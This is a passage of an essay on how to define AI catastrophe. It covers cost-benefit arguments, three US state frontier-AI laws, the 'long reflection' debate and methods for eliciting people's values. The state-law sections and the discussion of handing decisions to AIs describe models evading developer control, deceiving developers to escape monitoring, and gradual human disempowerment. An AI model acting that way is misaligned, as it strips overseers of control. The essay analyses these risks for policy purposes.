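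The package therefore passes the test. Americans already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures throughout. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

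Their weakest figure is the 0.1-point cut in risk. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They do not build the figure up from evidence about each measure. On their most cautious assumptions about everything else, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, so a sceptic who halved their estimate would reject it. On the less cautious assumptions about the value of life and the discount rate, it breaks even at about 0.025 points.

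AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. Under the same cautious assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000.

The threshold of 5 billion deaths matters much less than it may seem, because the analysis leaves out the benefit of preventing smaller disasters, and a lower threshold would only strengthen the result. Shulman and Thornley say that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they only made pandemics like COVID-19 less likely. One estimate puts the cost of that pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. Advocates of acting on a provisional definition have this kind in mind, one that lets people agree on the spending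 while they still disagree about where to put the threshold.

The definition fits AI less well than it fits pandemics. Ord's 10% estimate is for existential catastrophe, which can include futures where people survive but permanently lose control. Some of those futures would not involve 5 billion deaths, so part of his 10% may fall outside Shulman and Thornley's definition. They don't use the 10% directly in their cost-benefit result, but they do in their estimate of an American's chance of dying.

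### Where the cost-benefit argument stops

Shulman and Thornley limit their conclusion to what citizens are willing to pay for. In their view, governments should fund measures that pass the cost-benefit test, and may add spending that citizens support for moral reasons. One example is a refuge where a few survivors could shelter and later rebuild civilisation. It would save hardly anyone now alive, but it could prevent the permanent loss of humanity's future. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects. Longtermists are free to persuade people to contribute more, but Shulman and Thornley think they should not urge governments, even in private, to go beyond what citizens will support. They argue that longtermists owe their fellow citizens that respect, and that people who feared longtermists would go too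 far might shut them out of politics.

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit, because the best ways to reduce existential risk also save living people at low cost. Once those measures are in place, each further one reduces the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratory research might halve the chance of an outbreak, and a monitoring network might halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would lower the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would lower it by only another 0.25.

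This reasoning is less persuasive for anyone who thinks the best protection against AI catastrophe requires large sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation of new technology could deprive living people of better goods and cures for disease. If only a long slowdown in AI development would prevent extinction, longtermists might want it above all else even if it failed a test based on the interests of living people. Shulman and Thornley also accept that the two approaches rank some risks differently. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about fifty times as likely as a nuclear war that permanently destroys humanity's potential, so preventing nuclear war ranks higher for someone counting lives than for someone guarding the long-term future. Their argument shows that one can justify spending more without settling what a catastrophe is, but one may still need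 to settle it to choose between projects.

A calculation based on what people will pay to avoid death also leaves out the loss of human control, unless that loss kills people. Counting moral willingness to pay could in principle correct this, since citizens might pay to protect self-government as they would to protect wilderness, but someone would have to survey them to find out.

### Three states and one threshold

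American states have already adopted a provisional definition of AI catastrophe and attached legal duties to it. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, and then convened a group of experts. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes a reaction to the group's work that said policymakers "must act with haste to impose reasonable guardrails". The bill that followed, SB 53, was much narrower, and a California State Assembly analysis describes its approach as "very light-touch". Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. According to the National Law Review, its effective date is January 2026, with some provisions following a year later.

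New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and rewrote it in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315. When Governor JB Pritzker signed that bill, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Both laws take effect in January 2027.

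AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law in a database of AI policy documents, contains the definition. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

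- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could already find elsewhere, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The amended New York law, as published on the New York State Senate website, uses the same definition and adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also uses the same definition.

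All three laws apply to "frontier" models, which developers train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model is dangerous. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

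| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Yearly official review | From 2027, of which models and developers the law covers | From 2028, with recommended updates to any part of the law | From 2029, with recommended updates to any part of the law |

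Shulman and Thornley require 5 billion deaths, a hundred million times the statutes' threshold of 50. A low threshold is useful in a law about precautions because it makes developers prepare for disasters that are more likely and easier to study than extinction. But the legal definition does not rank extinction as worse than an attack that injures sixty people, so it is enough to begin preventing catastrophes but not to decide how to divide effort among them.

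### What the laws leave out

Gradual loss of control falls outside the definition. Suppose governments and companies handed decisions to AI systems over twenty years, until people could no longer take them back. None of the three laws would treat this as a catastrophic risk, because no single incident would have caused mass casualties or destroyed a billion dollars of property. Evading human control counts only if it leads to that amount of harm in one incident. The exclusion for lawful federal activity also leaves out a government that lawfully used AI to make its power permanent. Because the casualties must be people, no amount of suffering by animals or AI systems can meet the threshold.

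Someone who mainly fears permanent disempowerment could still support these laws. Large developers must describe how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company will get round human oversight. They must also report "critical safety incidents", which include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception must be reported even if nobody has been hurt, so officials could hear early about behaviour that might lead to a wider loss of control. But the reporting duty still depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, because the behaviour has to make a sudden disaster more likely. Officials would learn little from these reports about a slow and voluntary transfer of power.

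### When a provisional definition hardens

A rough definition is harmless only if people can still change it after building institutions around it. Regulators hire staff and collect statistics to match a definition, and companies pay for systems to comply with it. Both then have a reason to keep it, even if they would not choose it if they were starting again.

Shulman and Thornley note that American researchers often judge a medical treatment worth funding if it costs less than $50,000 per quality-adjusted year of life. This threshold has no special moral basis. It became prominent in the mid-1990s, and nobody has updated it for inflation or rising incomes, which would have more than doubled it. At a threshold of $100,000, Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of the benefit of their package is $412 billion, just above its cost. At $50,000, the benefit would be $206 billion, and the package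 as a whole would fail. Whether a government should spend $400 billion could therefore depend on a number that researchers kept out of habit, although Shulman and Thornley believe that many of the individual measures would pass even at the lower threshold.

The AI laws are too new to show the same thing happening over decades, but their short history contains some signs of it. New York's original bill used a different concept, "critical harm", which according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act* meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and replaced it three months later. The change was meant to bring the law closer to California's, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. Legislators can therefore change a threshold quickly, at least before a law takes effect. But aligning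 the two laws will make the next change harder, because a state that adopted a broader definition would give up the uniformity New York had just gained.

Illinois went further than the other two states on enforcement. Earlier drafts in New York and California had required independent audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the requirement did not survive in either state. Illinois restored it, yet adopted a definition of catastrophic risk that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the others. Illinois legislators may only have been satisfied with the definition, or wanted to spare companies from working with several, but they did reconsider the duties without changing the definition those duties depend on.

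States are also building institutions that rely on the definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Large developers will pay its running costs. In Illinois, independent auditors will check each year whether large developers have complied with duties based on the same definition. The laws also let states accept some federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own, but only if those rules aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk as the states define it. These arrangements have practical advantages, but each gives more people a reason to keep the definition as it is.

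### Putting revision on the calendar

Those who favour acting now reply that legislators can decide in advance when to review a definition. An official number need not stay fixed. The Department of Transportation, for example, has revised its guidance on the value it places on saving a life, and it gives the figure for a particular year. The $50,000 threshold has no comparable routine for revision.

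All three AI laws schedule reviews, but California's does not require a review of its definition of "catastrophic risk". By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which models and companies the law covers. In its findings, the legislature says that new legislation may be needed if smaller companies' models become dangerous, but does not mention the possibility that the state has misjudged which harms are catastrophic.

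New York and Illinois have wider review clauses. Their agencies must produce yearly reports that include any "recommended updates", which can cover any part of the law. An official could recommend adding gradual disempowerment to the definition, but nobody has to consider the question. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have directed a state department to review definitions and standards. Its last recorded action was a referral to the House Rules Committee in February 2026.

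The laws also require large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer could use this review to add slow loss of control to the risks it tracks, or to raise a threshold that had become inconvenient. It would have to defend the change in public, but the laws do not require the new version to be better. A company's review also cannot change the statutory definition, which sets the minimum that every framework must cover.

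A scheduled review works best when the reviewers know what evidence would change their minds. Officials can adjust the value of a life for inflation, or raise a computing threshold when ordinary models pass it. They have no similar way to measure whether losing control of the future is as bad as dying. California tells its reviewers to consider technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, but a better moral argument would not clearly fall under any of these. To keep its definition of catastrophe provisional, California's legislature could add "catastrophic risk" to the terms reviewed each year and say whose moral judgement the reviewers should seek.

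## The case for leaving the question to later reflection

Some philosophers would leave the moral question of what counts as a catastrophe open for thousands of years. They think people today should prevent only the events that would make later moral inquiry impossible, so that later generations, who should know more and reason better, can decide which futures are worth having. A funder who accepts this has to work out which outcomes would permanently prevent that inquiry, but not whether losing control of AI is as bad as extinction.

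William MacAskill, a co-author of *Moral Uncertainty*, made the case in two 2018 podcast interviews. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints long passages from them. MacAskill started from the history of moral error, noting that even Aristotle, who devoted himself to ethics, defended slavery. But he wanted to deal with AI before settling what is right. "The key thing is to punt it," he said. He thought humanity should first lower the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then spend a very long time working out what is valuable, a period he called the long reflection. He imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, with far more intelligence and knowledge than anyone has now. Until they finished, they would commit only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as greater empathy and better cooperation.

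MacAskill thinks 10,000 years of reflection would be a short delay, because Earth may have up to a billion years left. The same fraction of an eighty-year life is about seven hours, less than most people would spend choosing a career. But the comparison treats humanity as one long-lived person. Everyone now alive would die long before the reflection ended, so someone who cares mainly about present people has little reason to value its conclusions.

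### Ord's three phases

Toby Ord set out the idea in *The Precipice*, and the economist Robin Hanson (2021) quotes the relevant passages at length in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* to attack them. Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. In the first, humanity reaches "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. The second is the Long Reflection, and in the third humanity sets about achieving its potential. During the reflection, people need enough confidence in their broad aims before they take any bold step that could fix much of the future for good, such as genetically changing human biology, but they need not agree on a complete moral theory.

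Ord described the Long Reflection further in comments on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post that proposes a rival to it. He would not give the Long Reflection a formal structure, because philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over three thousand years without one, and a formal structure might trap the process. Ideally it would last thousands of years, and he has calculated that it could last millions before humanity lost an appreciable fraction of its future. He also meant it to come before superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. People would put off technologies that might pose an existential risk until they were sure the risk was low or unavoidable, or until they had found a safer version. Meanwhile they could use narrower tools, such as software that proves theorems.

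*Moral Uncertainty*, which Ord co-wrote with MacAskill, has the opposite emphasis and calls for moral research now. Its closing pages do not mention a long reflection, but they speak of resolving the deep moral questions only "one day" and say that we must do the best we can in the meantime. A funder can follow both books by paying for moral research today without making safety work wait for the results. If she can afford only one kind of work, *The Precipice* would have her put safety first, though *Moral Uncertainty* gives her a reason to fund the moral research.

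### Letting AI do the reflecting

A 2026 version of the idea would take much less time. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in the newsletter of the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, accepts that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years while people reflected. But it argues that once AI can do intellectual work cheaply, a few years of AI-assisted reflection might achieve more than people would in a thousand.

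The essay's main reason for reflecting first is that acting on the wrong moral theory could forfeit most of the future's potential value, or even make the future bad overall. Totalism, one theory of how to value a population, adds up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories add up only how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a civilisation creates a trillion minds with a welfare of 0.5 each. A totalist would count this as a gain of half a trillion, and a critical-level theorist would count it as a loss of the same size. The argument does not require objective moral truths. Someone who thinks beauty is subjective can still see the point of thinking carefully before trying to make the universe beautiful.

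The same blogger, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, written during a visit to the research organisation Forethought. The essay argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions as well as study the ethics behind them. Developers could make AIs more virtuous than people, since evolution did not select people for virtue. AIs could also become more intelligent than people and decide fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. The blogger thinks advice from AIs would not be enough, because people seldom act on moral arguments even when they accept them. For example, many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it.

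MacAskill considered something similar in 2018. According to MichaelA's extracts, he said it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell obedient AIs to find out what is right and then do it. He wanted AIs to supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people made the judgements. He allowed that people might gradually hand decisions over to AIs, perhaps over a very long time.

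Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over power to just any AI, and sets six conditions:

- There must be strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims. It could come from consistently good behaviour when they had the chance to misbehave, or from research that reads a model's motives from its inner workings.
- They must be good at philosophy and want to find the moral truth. Professional philosophers could judge whether they surpass the best humans.
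- They must not want to lock in whatever they happen to value at the time.
- Their preferences must be coherent, changing only for good reasons. Today's models do not meet this condition.
- They must be intelligent enough for the decisions they take over, and immensely superior to people before they take over most of them.
- They must first prove themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company, and then advise people on large ones for a time.

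Someone would have to check the third and fourth conditions together. An AI that changed its mind about the value of human self-government might be learning or drifting. To tell which, the examiners would have to judge whether its reasons were good, which would require some of the moral insight they hoped to get from the AI.

The blogger prefers values that change through argument to values that stay fixed or change without guidance. Keeping a civilisation's values fixed over very long periods would be like letting the ancient Egyptians impose theirs on every later society. But if nobody guides the change, the values that spread most efficiently will dominate, and these need not be good by anyone's standards. Reflective AIs offer a way for values to change for better reasons. They would follow moral truths if there are any, and otherwise act as a parliament of the moral theories that people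 would hold after ideal reflection. In one illustration, half the seats go to totalists, 30% to people with person-affecting views and 20% to critical-level theorists.

Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on such a compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that a world with no moral guidance would have less than a tenth of that. Together, these guesses imply that an unguided future would lose more than 99% of the possible value. The case that a handover is worth its risks depends heavily on these guesses, so anyone who thinks ordinary human government would do much better has less reason to accept those risks.

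### Which outcomes would end the inquiry

Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that many people regard a handover to AI as a potentially existential catastrophe, and says that in the best future humans would be "disempowered in some sense". Someone who counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe would therefore have to go through one to learn what a catastrophe is. They could refuse only by relying on a definition they were supposed to leave for later.

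The slower version has the same circularity. To prevent only the outcomes that would make later inquiry impossible, people must first list them, and that list is already a partial definition of catastrophe. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* raises a related objection, that reducing existential risk may require some of the same irreversible decisions the reflection was meant to settle, so it may be a mistake to treat security and reflection as separate stages. Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) is one source of this objection. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Stocker suspects that removing existential risk would take a global government or a single dominant power. Whoever created such a power to make time for reflection would already have decided who governs.

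A partial definition could still be useful if it were easier to agree on than a full one. The table applies the partial definition to the kinds of outcome that count as AI catastrophe under some definitions but not others.

| Outcome | Does it end moral inquiry? | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Every intelligent being dies | Yes | Very little |
| A dictatorship rules the world permanently | Probably | Whether its rulers would allow inquiry and act on it |
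| Humans die out, but thoughtful machines survive | Unclear | Whether machines can continue the inquiry for us |
| Humans live well under AIs they cannot overrule | Unclear | Whether inquiry has to be in human hands |
| Half of humanity dies and the rest recover | No | Whether this is a catastrophe anyway |
| Vast suffering occurs, then stops | No | Whether this is a catastrophe anyway |

People can easily agree on the first row and fairly easily on the second. Even people who disagree about nearly everything else in ethics can agree that nobody will correct a moral mistake once every mind that could notice it is gone. The partial definition is enough for a measure that protects against a pandemic capable of killing everyone.

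Supporters of later reflection disagree about the outcomes in the third and fourth rows, which are specific to AI. Ord would delay superintelligence until people had reflected on whether and how to build it. Bentham's Bulldog worries that short-term efforts to prevent a handover will make one less likely ever to happen, and is wary of many measures against gradual disempowerment. Both want moral inquiry to continue, but Ord would delay the technology that Bentham's Bulldog expects to carry it out. A funder could not follow both, and would need a view about whether human control matters to choose between them.

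Outcomes in the last two rows leave later inquiry intact, so a strict version of the view would give no priority to preventing them. Someone who mainly fears suffering or mass death would find that hard to accept. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, gives another reason why people who put suffering first should not rely on later reflection. Supporters of later reflection say that if humanity survives, wiser descendants can adopt a suffering-focused ethics and act on it. Gloor replies that this helps only in futures controlled by careful, altruistic people, where most of the worst outcomes have already been avoided. He expects most future suffering to come from futures in which events pass a point of no return by accident and compassionate people never gain control. He still gives the argument some weight because our descendants will know more and might find that suffering-focused views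 have different implications from those we expect.

People can agree more easily on a partial definition that covers the clearest cases than on a full one, but the partial definition is not neutral. It prioritizes threats to the long-term future over terrible events from which humanity recovers, and that priority is one of the points in dispute.

### Whether the world could stop to think

Hanson doubts that anyone could hold a long reflection without doing great harm. He argues that small choices by many people tend to push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and would amount to world government. Citizens would grow up in a static society and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection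 required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it from ever ending.

Ord calls this a straw man in his comments on Dai's post. He and MacAskill want to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and neither proposed banning all new technology until the thinking was over. In the passages from *The Precipice* that Hanson quotes, Ord also rejects running the world as one big country and guesses that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be better.

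This reply answers the charge of totalitarianism, but rules that applied only to superintelligence and space settlement could miss a gradual loss of control to AI, as the American state laws do. Rules broad enough to cover it would have to govern ordinary decisions in every country, which is the kind of control Hanson fears.

In a forum discussion, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one defender proposed a different boundary: society could allow changes that are extremely hard to reverse and forbid only those that nobody could reverse even in principle. Another participant answered that, if one ignores how hard a reversal would be, perhaps nothing except total extinction is irreversible. The defender's rule would then permit almost everything, including a world dictatorship that a large enough revolt could in theory overthrow. A third participant thought people would not accept delays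 that harmed them personally. To this participant, it seemed unrealistic to fund Alzheimer's research yet forbid treatments that let people live past 120 until philosophers had decided whether an ageless society was a good idea.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that holding back material progress could also undermine rationality and the capacity for moral progress. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* similarly argued that each step in a long chain of argument may contain an error, so the longer people reason without testing their ideas against experience, the more likely they are to go badly wrong. That reader would let reflection and expansion go on together. Ord's version partly meets the objection, since science and most technology would continue, but people could not test the postponed steps by experience.

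### Whether reflection would converge

MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with enough time would come to agree. He said in the interviews MichaelA collected that if they did not, he would become more suspicious of the idea that a correct answer exists.

One commenter on Dai's post expects slightly different ways of reflecting to produce sharply different values. Someone might begin with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy, and whichever they read first would affect how they understood the rest. More intelligence would not obviously remove this effect. The commenter also doubts that people can judge futures very unlike anything they have experienced. A teenager may sincerely want to be a doctor, train for ten years and discover in the first month of work that she hates it. She can change career, but if a civilisation rebuilt the universe around a mistaken idea of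 happiness, there might be nobody left who could notice the mistake.

If the commenter is right, people cannot put off every moral choice by starting a reflection, because choosing how it begins influences its conclusions. But doubt that reflection will converge does not support settling the definition first, since an inquiry carried out this year would also depend on where it began and would have less time to correct itself. This doubt is a better reason to avoid irreversible choices based on any single theory. The commenter suggests starting with improvements that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty, and not pursuing any one set of values to the limit.

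Supporters of reflection can also fall back on compromise. MacAskill floated dividing the universe equally among ten billion people, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. He thought this would turn out pretty well, but worried that many people might fail to reach the correct moral view, if there is one. The moral parliament proposed by Bentham's Bulldog avoids dividing up territory, but it requires knowing what share of people would hold each theory after ideal reflection. If reading books in a different order can turn a totalist into a critical-level theorist, there is no single correct set of shares.

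Careful reflection tends to remove inconsistencies, so it might also lead to a tidy set of views that nobody wants. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if rationality requires coherence, we should welcome the result, and if it doesn't, AIs that are good at philosophy will see no need to impose it. The second half of this reply depends on such AIs being right about what rationality requires. Training and testing them for coherence, as the blogger recommends, might lead them to favor it whether or not it is justified.

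### Status, power and deference to machines

Dai thinks more time would not fix what is wrong with human reflection. He argues that people care a great deal about power and social status, which one person can gain only at another's expense, and seldom admit it when they discuss how the future should go. In practice, he says, morality is largely a status game that discourages careful philosophy. People are easily swayed by flattery and clever arguments, and they overestimate their own competence. He therefore proposes a "Long Self-Correction", in which humanity slowly repairs these faults before it builds very powerful AI. He is hopeful because people have made moral progress over long periods, for reasons he finds mysterious.

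Ord largely agrees with the diagnosis and sees the repair as part of the Long Reflection, but he and Dai disagree about the order. Dai thinks humanity can become secure only once the repair is mostly complete, because flawed people might steer the process into a dead end or stop it early out of overconfidence. Ord would still "put out the current fires" first, and expects most such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. This is more plausible for a slow cultural process than for a reflection that AI compresses into a few years. Another commenter warned against treating the pursuit of status simply as a fault, since it motivates much of what people achieve and helps hold institutions together.

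The blogger Bentham's Bulldog has a similarly low opinion of human moral motivation but concludes the opposite, that AIs should make the decisions. For this to work, people with the faults Dai describes would have to recognise a machine that lacked them. The proposed test, a survey of professional philosophers, relies on the kind of judgement Dai distrusts. The blogger also recognises that companies or governments might build AIs to serve their own interests, and suggests giving power to the leading models from several companies only when they agree on a plan. Requiring agreement would protect against one company's private agenda, but less well against errors that all the models had picked up from similar training. A commenter on Dai's post fears that a few prolific and similar AI systems would come to dominate society's thinking, when moral progress has depended on many people with different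 blind spots correcting one another.

Even flawless moral advice might harm the people who take it. Aristotle held that practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in particular situations, is part of living a good human life, and that people acquire it by using it. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry that we may lose this ability if machines make more and more of our moral choices. Yang (2026) discusses their worry in *Against Moral Deference*, an essay in a Boston College undergraduate journal.

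Yang thinks people will defer less than this worry assumes. For Aristotle, an agent is responsible for an act only if it acts voluntarily and knows what it is doing. Yang argues that an advanced machine might meet the first condition but would fail the second, because seeing what matters morally depends on feelings such as fear, shame and pity. Yang concludes that people would have to go on deliberating, since machines could not bear responsibility. This is a good reason for people to stay involved, but weak evidence that they will, because an official can remain answerable for a decision and still approve whatever the machine recommends.

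Bentham's Bulldog argues that keeping people in charge would often make decisions worse, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would play worse if a beginner could veto his moves. Anyone can see who won a chess game, and the blogger concedes that ethics may not allow that kind of checking, but expects developers to find ways to build AIs that are good at philosophy. As a further protection, people should be able to reverse an early handover through a legal process. They could use it only if the AIs still obeyed the law, and they would know when to use it only if they had kept enough practical wisdom to recognise a bad moral decision.

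## The case for asking the people affected

A funder who doubts her own moral judgement can ask people alive today, who would die or lose control of their lives in an AI catastrophe, rather than wait for wiser descendants or reflective machines. There are two arguments for asking them, and each implies a different use for the answers.

There are two arguments for asking the people affected. The first is that their views are evidence. Someone who has lived under a dictatorship may understand the loss of self-government better than a philosopher who has only read about it. The second is that people who bear a risk are entitled to help decide which risks are unacceptable, even if their judgement is no better than the funder's. Similarly, a surgeon who is certain that an operation would help a patient still needs the patient's consent.

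### Evidence or entitlement

The first argument fits the formula for the value of information. A survey is an inquiry that may be wrong, and it helps the funder in the invented example only if it could lead her to switch from the international project to audits. If most people say they fear disempowerment as much as extinction, but she trusts surveys too little to switch, she should still back the project.

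On the second argument, she may not be free to. If the people affected have the authority to reject the project and do so, she must back the audits, which by her estimate yields 46 instead of 55. The formula counts this as a loss of 9, so it could never favor consulting people simply because they have a right to be heard. The entitlement argument instead requires a fair procedure, in which someone identifies the people at risk, informs them, gives them a real chance to refuse, and abides by the result. This removes some options before the funder calculates anything, though she can still use the formula to choose among the rest.

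IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* makes a version of this argument about foreign aid. IDinsight, a research organisation that surveys people in poor countries, asks whose values should decide when a funder must choose between saving lives and raising incomes. It sees setting priorities as a form of power, and wants funders to consult recipients continually instead of measuring their preferences once.

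The argument is harder to apply to AI because everyone on Earth bears the risk. If each person had a veto, nobody could build very powerful AI, but nobody could create an international authority to control it either. Majority voting would avoid the deadlock, but someone would have to choose the voters and write the question. Legislatures already have rules for both, and three American state legislatures have set thresholds for catastrophic risk. People in other countries face many of the same risks but had no vote.

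### Asking only what the decision needs

The funder cannot ask people about every future that AI might bring. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a way to ask fewer questions. Its example is a pregnant woman deciding whether to test for Down's syndrome. Both tests increase the risk of miscarriage, and the best choice depends on how she feels about many possible outcomes, 108 in the paper's model. Doctors often avoided the problem by recommending a test to every woman over 35, whatever she valued.

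Chajewska and her co-authors start with a probability distribution over what the woman might value, which they estimate from the recorded values of similar women. They narrow it with questions of a standard form: would she prefer a particular outcome for certain, or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise? If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, a woman who prefers the certain outcome must value it at more than p. A computer program then repeats four steps:

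1. It finds the plan that is best given the average of the values she might hold.
2. It estimates how much she can expect to lose by following that plan instead of the one that suits her true values. If the loss is below a threshold set in advance, it stops.
3. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information.
4. It discards the values that her answer rules out, and returns to the first step.

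They also prove that the best question about any outcome lies at a point where two plans are equally good. An invented case shows why. Suppose a treaty would lower the probability of extinction by 4 percentage points but raise the probability of permanent disempowerment by 10, so that the probability of a good future falls by 6. Let a good future be worth 1, extinction 0, and disempowerment some unknown amount u. The treaty then changes expected value by

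0.10 × u − 0.06,

which is positive only if u is greater than 0.6. An adviser therefore needs to ask a person one thing: would she prefer certain disempowerment to a gamble with a 60% chance of a good future and a 40% chance of extinction? If she would, she should support the treaty.

If the adviser initially thinks every value of u from 0 to 1 is equally likely, he will advise against the treaty, because u averages 0.5. There is a 40% chance that she prefers certain disempowerment. In that case u averages 0.8 and the treaty is worth 0.02, so the question is worth 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008. Learning u exactly would be worth no more. A question about a gamble with a 10% chance of a good future would be worth nothing, since he would advise against the treaty whatever she answered.

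Chajewska and her co-authors tested the method on the recorded values of 51 pregnant women, using four-fifths of the records to build the distribution and the rest to test it. Depending on the mother's age, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with a loose stopping threshold and 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter one. On the scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was at most 0.04 with the loose threshold and 0.015 with the strict one. Some women would have had much larger losses, of up to 0.28 under the loose threshold.

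This stopping rule leaves out the effort of answering, though Chajewska and colleagues suggest including it. A later paper, *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, says that one can safely ignore information about preferences if the effort of getting it outweighs the improvement in the decision. The adviser would then stop once no remaining question was worth the effort.

The method works better for a woman making her own choice than for choosing a policy that affects everyone. Suppose half the population values disempowerment at 0.9 and the other half at 0.2. The average is 0.55, so an adviser who used the average would reject the treaty, although half the people have good reason to want it. Whether to average people's values, count votes or protect those with most to lose is a moral question. The program also accepts every answer as given, but people's answers about catastrophe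 depend heavily on how researchers ask.

### Extinction and near-extinction

Shulman and Thornley cite a survey from *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) as evidence of public disagreement. The researchers adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, asking people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. People who chose the last two thought extinction uniquely bad, because the difference between those outcomes is fewer deaths but also the loss of humanity's future.

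They randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question, and repeated the study with 855 Americans. They gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Among those who gave the expected ranking, the table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
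|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Humanity's future will be wonderful if it survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and overlook the long term. The reminder may therefore have helped people notice something they would have cared about anyway. But it mentioned that survivors could have a long future without mentioning that this future might be miserable, so it may also have steered them. The study cannot separate these explanations. Each participant saw only one version, so the study also did not record anyone changing their mind.

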